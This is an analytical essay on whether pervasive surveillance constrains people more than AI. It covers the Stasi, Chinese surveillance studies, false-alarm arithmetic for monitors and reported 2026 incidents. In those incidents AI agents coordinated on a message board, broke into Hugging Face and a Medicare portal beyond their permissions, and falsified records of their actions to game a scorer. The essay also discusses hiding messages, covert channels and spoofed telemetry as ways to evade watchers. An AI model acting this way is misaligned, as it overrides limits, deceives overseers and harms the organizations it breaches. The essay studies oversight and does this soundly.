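The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, got much of its information from ordinary citizens who reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 informers (0.84 percent of the population). *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people who had lived among more informers were still less trusting years after the Stasi had gone.

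As in China, a simple comparison is unreliable, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people already distrusted the state. The central government in Berlin decided nearly everything, but the Stasi's district offices ran their own territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. The economists therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which could have similar people and the same laws but different numbers of informers. They predicted each county's number of informers from the numbers in the rest of its district, so that the county's own troubles would not distort the result. They also accounted for how strongly each county had risen up against the regime in 1953.

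On average, 0.38 percent of a county's residents were informers who actively spied. One standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, or about one more informer for every 700 residents. An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations in surveys from 2003 and 2008. It also made people more willing to retaliate when wronged, by 0.18 standard deviations, and less likely to take part in politics, and it reduced their earnings by 84 euros a month. The version of the study published in a journal in 2021 also reports a lasting loss of trust.

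A tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect, although it is remarkable that there was any effect 14 years after the Berlin Wall fell. It may have been larger while the Stasi existed. Every county had informers, so the study compares people who lived under heavy surveillance with people who lived under somewhat less. It cannot show what a country without surveillance would have been like. The economists did not examine whether counties with more informers had fewer protests in 1989, which would have been a more direct test of premise 3.

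Their result suggests that surveillance makes it harder to find allies, because a person who distrusts strangers is less likely to confide in one. Lichter and colleagues quote the historian Popplewell, who wrote that the Stasi prevented "independent discussion in all but the smallest groups". That exception matters because organizing often begins in small groups.

It is unclear whether surveillance by machines would damage trust in the way it was damaged in East Germany, where the other person might be an informer. If a device around everyone's neck recorded each conversation, people would have no particular reason to suspect their friends, but they would have reason to keep quiet around all of them. Friendships might survive this better than they survived the Stasi, but they would be of little use for planning protest or opposition.

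### Reading under surveillance

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures showed the public how much of the world's internet traffic American intelligence could collect. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used the disclosures as a natural experiment, comparing how often people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after them. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend also changed. Penney took the change in the trend as a sign of a lasting chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or action for fear of being watched.

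American intelligence agencies had been collecting data long before the public learned of it in June 2013. The study therefore separates deterrence from detection better than the Chinese evidence does. However, page counts do not show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Reading an encyclopedia is also very different from organizing. People who gave up something so harmless would not necessarily give up a conspiracy. They may have stopped reading precisely because it mattered so little to them, and people trying to stop a catastrophe have much more reason to accept a risk.

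*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, an essay of July 2026, applies Penney's later book on chilling effects to AI. Surveillance has a stronger effect when it is aimed at you personally, when you are unsure what it will lead to and when somebody with authority is behind it, and these influences add up. The essay predicts that AI will combine them all in a system that works like a speed camera for every rule and notifies people of their offense on the spot. It also warns that if nobody dares to break a rule even in private, a society may never discover that the rule was wrong, a danger that the studies of protest miss. Same-sex relationships and marijuana became acceptable in many places because people first broke the rules and others saw that little harm came of it. The essay offers no measurements, but it extends premise 3 in a plausible way: people may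 lose the chance to form an unpopular opinion as well as the chance to share it.

### Schneier on spying without spies

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Spying* (2025), distinguishes surveillance from spying. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, what he bought and whom he talked to, while a detective hired to spy reports what the person said. Phones, credit cards and email made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everybody, but spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

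A rough calculation shows how much labor it would have taken to listen to every conversation in East Germany. The country had about 17 million people. If each of them talked for one hour a day, always to one other person, that would make 8.5 million hours of conversation a day, or nearly 60 million a week. Listening to all of it would have taken about 1.5 million people working 40 hours a week, more than six times the number of Stasi employees and informers combined. The Stasi therefore had to choose whom to listen to, and it did not hear most conversations.

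Schneier argues, much as Bostrom did in his 2023 interview, that AI removes this limit. Software can already summarize a meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic and identify who is discussing each one, and an operator can run as many copies as it can pay for. He concedes that the software makes mistakes, but so do people, and it is improving quickly. An operator could ask for everyone who is planning to attend a protest, or uncover an organization that has no membership list by looking for a person whose instructions others pass on. It could also search past conversations, which makes secrecy much harder than it was under the Stasi. A conspirator used to be fairly safe once a conversation had ended without anybody overhearing it. If the operator keeps recordings, a remark that goes unnoticed this year may expose the speaker next year, when the software is better or the operator knows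 what to ask.

The Chinese studies support part of this. *AI-tocracy* found that cameras reduced unrest substantially when combined with facial recognition software but had no effect alone, which suggests that there had been too few people to watch the footage. Police departments that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. In 2011, King and colleagues found that censors still read posts by hand, because no software of the time could have matched their accuracy. A single website might employ up to 1,000 censors. Current language models could probably do much of that work.

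Software that listens to everyone still raises false alarms. Suppose it listens to 17 million people, 1,000 of whom are organizing against the operator, and it flags all 1,000, but also 1 percent of everyone else. That makes about 171,000 people, about 170,000 of them wrongly flagged. A police force that needs evidence for a court could not cope with so many false alarms. An operator that only wants to prevent organizing could warn all 171,000, or cut off their phones, without caring who was innocent. AI therefore removes the limit of human labor most completely for an operator that is willing to punish innocent people.

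### AI-assisted repression since 2025

Research on how governments use these tools is newer and mostly descriptive. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reviews some known cases. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China. Their owners had used ChatGPT to debug a program meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also used it to translate protest announcements and write sales pitches for the program. ChatGPT gave the program's developers the kind of help it might give any programmer, but did not do the monitoring itself.

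*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They include license-plate cameras in American towns, British police vans with facial recognition and a Chinese platform that, according to Hussain, links people's identity cards to their physical features and constantly checks for signs of instability. The researchers found that the same features made such systems useful for repression in democracies and autocracies, although in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ a great deal. Governments pooled data collected for administrative purposes and gave it to the police, the law had gaps, and operators ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge.

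The comparison relies on public English-language documents about systems that governments often prefer to keep secret, and it doesn't measure whether any of the six reduced protest. It matters here because premise 3 depends on an assumption about the operator. If a democracy's tools resemble a dictatorship's, having a decent operator today offers only limited reassurance about how the next operator will use them.

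### Seeing, understanding and the will to repress

Surveillance can fail to protect a government that doesn't see what people are doing, sees it but doesn't understand what will follow, or understands but is unwilling to use force. East Germany experienced all three at one time or another.

On June 17, 1953, strikes and demonstrations broke out across East Germany and surprised the regime, which greatly expanded the Stasi in response. By the 1980s, the Stasi could watch the opposition closely, but it understood much less than it saw. It had watched the prayers for peace at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig for years before the Monday demonstrations grew out of them in September 1989. On August 31, 1989, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his officers whether another June 17 was about to break out, and one of them assured him that it was not. The Stasi had files on the dissidents,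 but it also needed to know how many other people would join them, and those people did not know themselves until they saw the crowd.

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. By then everyone in power understood what was happening, and thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city. They let the marchers pass. Local party officials had joined an appeal for calm, the leadership in Berlin gave no order to shoot, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. More informers would not have changed the outcome, because the government already knew about the protest and lacked the will to stop it.

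Surveillance did not prevent protests in China in November 2022. On November 24, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that Covid restrictions had kept the victims from escaping. Within days, crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and at many universities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down. China had several hundred million surveillance cameras at the time, as well as the censors whom King and colleagues had studied.

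Surveillance could detect little before China's November 2022 protests, because few people had planned anything and the Urumqi fire had given millions of people the same grievance on the same evening. It worked better afterward, when the police used phone records and cameras to find people who had been there. The protests soon ended. In December the government dropped most of its Covid rules, partly because the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. So the protesters may have got much of what they wanted, even though the government could identify many of them.

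Iran shows what happens when a government remains willing to repress protest. At the end of December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and protests spread across the country. As Hussain notes, Iranian agencies had reportedly been using software to estimate the public mood from what people wrote, but this did not protect the government from the uprising. The government survived by killing people, and its security forces shot thousands in January 2026. It also shut down the internet, which made it harder for protesters to reach one another but cut off much of what the government could have learned by watching them online. The government apparently thought preventing communication was more useful than monitoring it.

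We cannot tell from these cases how often surveillance fails, because we don't hear about the uprisings that police prevented by arresting a few people beforehand. The crowds in Leipzig, Shanghai and Tehran all formed in the open and grew quickly, and their success or failure did not depend much on a secret plan. Surveillance seems to have been far less effective against this kind of resistance than against conspiracies, as one would expect if its main effect is to take away privacy.

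### From partial to total surveillance

The results from China don't reliably show how much total surveillance would add. If each standard deviation of facial recognition removes a quarter of the weather's effect on unrest, four standard deviations would remove all of it, assuming the relationship stays linear. But the plotted results extend only to two standard deviations above the average, and the relationship may not be linear beyond that.

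Every surveillance system so far has left people somewhere to go. East Germans could meet in churches or in their own kitchens, and those who learned to avoid one place could use another. The studies measure what surveillance does when such refuges exist, so they probably understate what it would do in a system without them, as Bostrom's Panopticon is designed to be. The last tenth of coverage may damage organizing more than the first nine-tenths, because a group can still plan as long as it has one room where nobody is listening.

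The line could also flatten, because the people who are easiest to frighten stay home first, and those who remain may not care who sees them. Crowds like the one in Petrograd in 1917 don't need to be planned in private. Better information also doesn't help a government whose soldiers won't fire on protesters. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of premise 3, in which pervasive surveillance would probably make it very hard to organize in secret against an operator willing to punish people for it, but open and sudden protest would remain possible.

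Open protest is less certain to be enough against an AI than the Leipzig example suggests. The marchers there succeeded because the people with guns, and those who gave them orders, could lose their nerve or change their minds. If an AI took over only the monitoring, those people would still be there. If it also commanded an AI police force like the one Bostrom imagines, a crowd of 70,000 would have no human police or commanders to win over.

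## Whether an AI is harder to watch than a person

Premise 4 is that a sufficiently capable AI can still act unnoticed under the surveillance that keeps people from organizing. If "sufficiently capable" only means capable enough to escape notice, the premise is true by definition and gives no information about any AI system that somebody might build. The premise is worth arguing about only if some other feature of AI, such as its speed, makes it harder to watch than a person. AI has several such features, but it also has some that make it much easier to watch.

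### Hidden messages, hidden paths and false readings

NIST, the American government's standards agency, defines steganography as communicating in a way that hides the existence of the communication (*steganography* entry), so a watcher would not know that a message exists. It defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorized path inside a system that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the system's rules (*covert channel* entry). A watcher would not know that this path exists. Spoofed telemetry is false readings sent to those who monitor a system, who would then not know whether a reading is true. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lists a similar danger to industrial plants, where operators may receive inaccurate information that disguises unauthorized changes.

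People can do all of these things, and did them long before computers existed. An embezzler who shows the auditor a false set of books is, in effect, spoofing telemetry. Encryption is different because it hides what a message says but not that the message exists. Bostrom would get around encryption by watching people's screens and keyboards, but seeing every word of a message helps a watcher little if he doesn't realize that another message is hidden in it.

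Steganography and covert channels help only those who need to communicate with each other. People who want to resist have to communicate a lot, while an AI that plans alone only has to hide its actions. Surveillance would therefore constrain people more than AI even if both were equally good at hiding messages, unless the AI worked through copies that had to consult one another.

How easily a person or an AI can falsify readings depends on their access to the monitoring system. Someone wearing Bostrom's freedom tag can't easily change what its camera records, but an AI that helps run the computers that report on it might be able to change the reports.

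### Following something without a body

The table compares a person and an AI from the point of view of somebody trying to watch them.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | A body, in one place at a time | Chips and a power supply, if the watcher knows where they are |
| Speed and number | Slow, and only one of each | Fast, and as many copies as the hardware can run |
| Motives | Usually familiar | Possibly unfamiliar |
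| Record of actions | Patchy, even with cameras | Potentially complete, if the watcher controls the hardware |
| Inner states | Guesswork | Open to inspection, though experts understand only part |
| Testing | A few times, and the person remembers | Repeatedly, on identical copies |
| Fear of punishment | Common | Uncertain |

When the police follow a person, they know where he is and whom to arrest, and arresting him usually stops him. They could see what an AI was doing and still be unable to locate or stop it. Its actions may show up on one company's computers while it runs on another's, and shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others.

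An AI is also fast. Bostrom's freedom officer may need minutes to question a suspicious wearer or send a drone, and an AI can do a great deal in that time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can fail if information is distorted or arrives late, or if the controller lacks "requisite variety", a cybernetics term for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. That includes being able to intervene often enough. An operator who saw everything an AI did would still lack requisite variety if they could respond only once an hour while the AI acted a thousand times a second.

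The operator can make the AI easier to watch by having it wait for approval before it moves money or changes a program. The operator can also pause the AI during a task, check its work and start it again, which the police can't do with a person. These checks give up some of the speed that made the AI worth using, so a company in a hurry may skip them. That would be a good reason to worry about the company, but it wouldn't show that AI is inherently hard to watch.

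The volume of AI activity is harder to deal with. If the AI systems in a country took a billion actions a day and a person could review each one in ten seconds, the work would take about 350,000 people working eight hours a day, about four times the regular staff of the Stasi. Software would have to do nearly all of the reviewing.

Whoever reads the logs may also fail to understand them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which considers how analysts might use public information to detect an AI that has escaped control, points out that such analysts usually work from goals they recognize, such as money or ideology. An AI's behavior may make sense given its goal and still mean nothing to them. For instance, an agent instructed to get its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it. Anybody could see that this was hostile after it happened, but preventive policing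 has to recognize the preparations for an act, which is difficult if nobody can guess what the AI is preparing for.

### What a watcher can do only to an AI

An AI without a body still has a location, because it runs on particular chips in particular buildings. It stops when those chips lose power. Governments could keep track of the chips.

The company that runs an AI can record everything the AI reads and writes and every command it gives. Unless the AI has found a covert channel, it can act on the outside world only through connections that the company set up and can monitor. A camera around a person's neck records what he says and does with his hands, but he can think through an entire plan without the camera recording any of it.

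At each step of an AI's thinking, its developer can read all the numbers that make up the AI's internal state. Researchers understand only part of what these numbers mean, and how much developers can learn from them in practice is an empirical question. But developers can learn much more from them than anyone can read directly from a person's brain.

The polygraph, the best-known tool for trying to detect what a person is hiding, records heart rate and similar responses while the person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies of its accuracy, most of them weak. Among people not trained to beat the test, the polygraph distinguished lies from truth about a specific incident at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The council expected worse results for general questions, such as whether an employee has ever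 revealed secrets. Honest people can fail the test because fear of being disbelieved affects the body in much the same way as lying. None of the alternatives the council considered had outperformed the polygraph.

The gap is widest in testing. A developer can put copies of an AI into the same situation a million times, change one detail at a time and make sure that no copy remembers the earlier tests. Suppose an AI misbehaves once in every ten million actions. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* tests is

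1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent at about 30 million tests. That is only 3 percent of the billion actions a day in the example above.

This calculation assumes that the AI behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it can recognize tests and behaves well in them, it may pass 30 million as easily as one, because its copies will recognize them too. People also behave better when they know somebody is testing them. But nobody can make a million copies of a person and look for the one situation in which he behaves differently.

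### Ninety-nine true alarms and a million false ones

If software has to read the logs, a lot depends on its mistakes. Suppose 100 of the billion daily actions are hostile. A detector catches 99 percent of the hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, so it raises 99 true alarms and about a million false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a given alarm is true is

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.99 × 10⁻⁷) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 0.0001,

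or about one in 10,000. It barely helps to catch more of the hostile actions, since a detector that caught all 100 would only add one true alarm to the million false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in ten million.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed that the network logged a million records a day and that two intrusions affected 20 of them. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. Axelsson was especially concerned about the person who has to answer the alarms. Nobody had studied how operators respond to false alarms about computer intrusions, but research on power stations, factories and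 ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before it was wrong half the time.

A large state could afford to check a million alarms a day. At ten minutes each, this would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. But each person would see a true alarm only about once every 210 working days, and it's hard to believe they would still be paying attention when it came.

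The same arithmetic limits the monitoring of people. In the earlier example, software that listens to a whole country raised about 170 false alarms for every organizer it found. The National Research Council considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If the examiners raised the threshold so that it flagged only 39 loyal employees, it would miss eight of the spies. Both results assume a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supports.

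Watching an AI differs from watching a person mainly in what the operator can do after an alarm. Doctors sometimes screen with an inaccurate test because they have a better one for patients who test positive. The council found no such follow-up test for spies, but there might be one for AI. Suppose the operator puts every flagged action through two more checks, each as accurate as the original detector and independent of it. About 97 true alarms and one false one would remain. Real checks would not be fully independent, because they will often all flag the same odd but harmless action and may all miss the same well-disguised hostile one. Still, extra checks on an AI can often be automatic, while an extra check on a person may mean searching his home.

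The operator could also block every action the detector flags. This would stop 99 of the 100 hostile actions, along with a thousandth of the AI's harmless work. It would be no use if the remaining hostile action were enough to cause a disaster, but blocking would do much less harm than cutting off the phone of every person whom software flags.

An AI is also easier to watch because it can run as many copies. Inspectors who check 10,000 of the million alarms at random have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one true alarm. If that alarm came from one copy of an AI, they have reason to suspect every other copy, whereas police who arrest a conspirator learn much less about his neighbors. The company can then shut down all the copies.

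### Whether an AI minds being seen

The alarm calculation leaves out deterrence, which lets an operator control people without answering many alarms. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably deterred some security violations, and that this effect came from people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy.

It is much less clear that an AI would hold back. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison might not deter them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly argues that a powerful AI outside human control might not weigh threats as a human enemy would. Developers could try to make punishment work by giving AI systems something to lose, but *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that a system with a strong interest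 in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

This argument is in tension with premise 4, however. An AI that didn't care whether anyone saw it would have no reason to hide. If a misaligned AI takes care to act unnoticed, it is presumably because people would otherwise stop it, so being watched does affect what it does. This doesn't require the AI to feel fear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that saying an agent has goals means only that it behaves in ways that tend to bring about certain results. Such an agent could avoid being caught because being caught would prevent those results.

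A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose it gains *V* if it succeeds and loses *C* if it fails, and watchers stop it with probability *q*. Compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*, or equivalently if

*q* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

A person who would lose nine times as much as he could gain will hold back once the risk of failure reaches 10 percent. An AI with nothing to lose (*C* = 0) will act unless it is certain to fail. But an AI that could try again later does have something to lose, because being caught now might deprive it of a better opportunity. Surveillance could therefore deter it until its prospects are good enough, and from the outside this waiting would look the same as good behavior.

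*Deviant Machines* (2026) finds no evidence in the cases it examines that AI systems anticipate punishment in the way classical deterrence theory requires. It warns that penalties can make misconduct harder to see without ending it. Current systems may be a poor guide to superhuman ones, which would be better at foreseeing consequences. But that foresight would also help them judge how long to wait before they could safely misbehave.

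Deterrence therefore supports the claim that surveillance constrains people more than superhuman AI. Fear of surveillance makes people give up things that no detector would have flagged. Some people, for example, apparently stopped reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. A frightened population can lose much of its ability to organize before the surveillance operator has identified a single organizer. An AI might delay a hostile act because of surveillance, but it wouldn't necessarily give up the harmless-looking work that makes the act possible.

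### Known and unknown hardware

Most of the advantages an AI's watchers have depend on access to the computers it runs on. In a monitored data center, the operator can log what the AI does, test copies of it, pause it and cut off its power. An AI could still go unnoticed there if its watchers misunderstood the logs or it falsified them. But people in the same building could hide their intentions from cameras far more easily, so premise 4 is not plausible as a general claim about AI under these conditions.

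An AI on hardware that nobody knows of is much harder to watch. The operator can't log its actions at the source or look inside it, and can see only its effects elsewhere, such as messages, payments and what people do on its behalf. A person in hiding also leaves only traces, but he has to eat, and a camera may recognize his face if he goes out.

How much an AI could accomplish in hiding depends partly on how much hardware it needs. An advanced AI chip uses roughly a kilowatt of power, about as much as a small electric heater. Ten such chips could run in a house, but 10,000 would need as much power as a small town, which the electricity company would notice.

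The AI also has to get onto the hidden hardware. If it comes from a monitored data center, its watchers have a chance to catch it leaving. If a person sets it up on his own machines, he is under the Panopticon's surveillance like everybody else. Watching people therefore constrains AI to some extent, because it makes it harder for a reckless person to start a dangerous system and for the system to find human helpers. An AI that needed many helpers would lose much of its advantage.

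Premise 4 refers to "the same surveillance" for people and AI. Tags, cameras and microphones take away nearly all of people's privacy but reach an AI mainly through its dealings with people. The premise is defensible if it means that surveillance designed to watch people would probably weaken an AI on unknown hardware proportionally less than it weakens people who need to organize in secret. The same may be true of an AI in a known data center if nobody makes proper use of the logs and tests. But an operator with access to the hardware can examine an AI more closely than anyone has ever been able to examine a person, so the premise is not defensible as a claim that AI is inherently harder to watch.

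## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection

In 2026, several leading developers disclosed that their AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) had got into other organizations' computers. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) mentions cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the cases below, the developers were running the agents in their own tests, so they could in principle record everything the agents did. Premise 4 looked weakest under these conditions, but OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with an attack on another company, and nearly eight weeks to learn that one of them had broken into an Australian government website.

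### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its AI models could break into software. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

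The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Many agents decided that their task was impossible and looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents divided up the work, gave each other assignments and persuaded some agents to risk their own tasks for the sake of the rest, much as people organizing against a powerful opponent would have to do.

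Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face sorts its security alerts with language models, which flagged the break-in. The company cut the agents off on July 13, after they had been inside for about two and a half days by its later estimate. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though it did not know whose. It had used AI to help review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

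The first AI models Hugging Face tried for this work refused much of it, because their safety rules didn't distinguish between a victim studying an attack and somebody planning one. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. A watcher who relies on AI may therefore face restrictions that the AI being watched does not.

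OpenAI still didn't know that it was responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, which the agents had also been breaking into. By July 20 the company had found evidence linking its agents to the attack, and it told the public the next day. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to make the connection, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces of OpenAI's systems.

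### Alarms that stopped nothing

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. The chronology in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on May 12, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed and became a message board. About two weeks later, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

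A security tool raised an alarm on June 27. According to the technical report that OpenAI published with its summary, the staff on call traced the alarm to the tests and the message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the tests. On July 4 the agents crashed the service that hosted the board by generating too much activity. OpenAI discovered that the service's security had failed and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. When OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, the leaders responsible for the response still did not realize that there had been a message board or why it mattered, and the agents had a new one the next day.

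Like the Stasi in Leipzig, OpenAI could see what was happening but didn't understand what it would lead to. Some OpenAI employees had seen the message board about eight weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, and others about three weeks before. This is poor evidence for premise 4, since an AI doesn't need to be good at hiding if the people who see it let it carry on. It is much better evidence that preventive policing of AI would be difficult, because staff who see agents misbehaving in a hacking test may well assume that the test explains it.

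OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning its agents write as they work and flags anything suspicious, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, so catching the same agents again is not a hard test. People would also have had to act on the alert, and people had already failed to act on one alarm. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause whatever sets off one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

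After OpenAI understood what had happened, it still had to find every version of the model mainly responsible. Staff reported that the whole family of models was shut down by July 23, but then they discovered another version in use and shut it down on July 29. An operator can switch off every copy of an AI only if it knows where they all are, and even the developer needed nine days to find them and shut them down.

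### Discovery and disclosure

Another OpenAI agent was researching Australian health spending on June 18 when a website run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, denied it some information. The agent got around this, opened files that were not public and wrote others to an internal server. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached patients' records. The website had blocked some of the agent's requests, but nobody in the government noticed that the agent had got in. According to Jose and Thomas, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why.

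OpenAI found the intrusion on August 11. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* explains that the company was reviewing its agents' past activity, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on September 10. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the email went to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Albanese told the public two weeks after the email.

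| Incident | Who discovered it | First access to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, the break-in | Hugging Face | Up to 2½ days | About 3 days |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI's role | OpenAI | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | 54 days | 44 days |

Only the time it takes to discover an incident shows how well anyone was watching. The 44 days between discovery and disclosure in the Medicare case reflect OpenAI's slowness to report and then the government's handling, which included delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese had good reason to complain about the wait, but it has no bearing on whether an AI can avoid detection.

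In the other cases, the time it took to detect a breach is easy to confuse with the time it took to disclose it. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to a Ukrainian report (bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*). Public confirmation came in September. The public therefore learned of the earliest Anthropic breach three to four months after it happened, and of Gemini's after three to five. These delays would support premise 4 if nobody noticed the breaches for most of that time, but would count against it if somebody noticed the same day and the company kept quiet.

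### Altered records

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because they had records of it, so it matters whether the agents could falsify those records. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that in at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, an agent had falsified the record of its actions. Every instance METR saw was a small trial. But its software missed at least one agent that investigators knew had done this, and METR couldn't rule out subtler alterations designed to be harder to find.

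OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied METR's transcripts. One possibility is that OpenAI's logs accurately stored the data they received, but some of that data was false. This would be spoofed telemetry, and storing it accurately doesn't help anyone monitoring the agents. The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This doesn't show that the agents used those credentials, but few human conspirators have had comparable access to the systems monitoring them.

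The agents seem to have been hiding from the automated scorer, not from people. Whenever METR found an agent reasoning about altering its record, the agent was trying to get a better score. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, and some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and then did it anyway. Investigators learned a great deal from this undisguised reasoning, but they may not be able to rely on it in the future, because OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a more recent model, became harder to monitor.

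### Agents that weren't hiding and people who weren't looking

Defenders of premise 4 can cite these cases as evidence. By the earlier calculation, a conspiracy of 700 people, each with a 1 percent chance of giving the rest away, has a 99.9 percent chance of exposure. Yet about 700 agents used OpenAI's own systems to organize an attack on another company, and for days nobody at OpenAI understood what they were doing. The agents also worked fast. Once they could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of its machines. Hugging Face discovered the break-in quickly compared with the other cases, but too late to prevent this. None of these systems was superhuman in general, so a more capable one might do better.

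The opposite reading starts from how much investigators could recover, including which agent proposed an idea, who took it up and often what each was thinking at the time. Police rarely learn as much about a human conspiracy, even when a member confesses. The agents left evidence throughout systems that OpenAI could read, so their conspiracy was not secret in any ordinary sense. OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. In a later experiment, restoring the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's breaches came from misconfigured tests. Developers can fix both kinds of mistake.

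The second reading seems closer to the truth for an AI on hardware that its operator controls. But the cases test premise 4 only loosely, because the agents weren't trying to hide from people and the people weren't looking very hard. Presumably, an AI determined to avoid human attention would be harder to catch, and an operator that read its logs would have caught these agents sooner. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows which side would gain more if both made an effort.

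The cases do support a narrower version of the premise. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would have contributed almost nothing, because no human planned the attack on Hugging Face or the entry into Medicare's website, and everything useful to investigators was in computer logs. On June 27, its wearable "freedom tags" would have recorded engineers reading an alert and deciding to leave the tests running.

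### The incidents nobody has found

We can't work out from the known incidents how often detection succeeds, because we know only about the incidents that somebody discovered. If agents broke into 100 systems, every break-in we knew about would be a discovered one, whether watchers had noticed five or 95. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody knows what share of all such cases these are.

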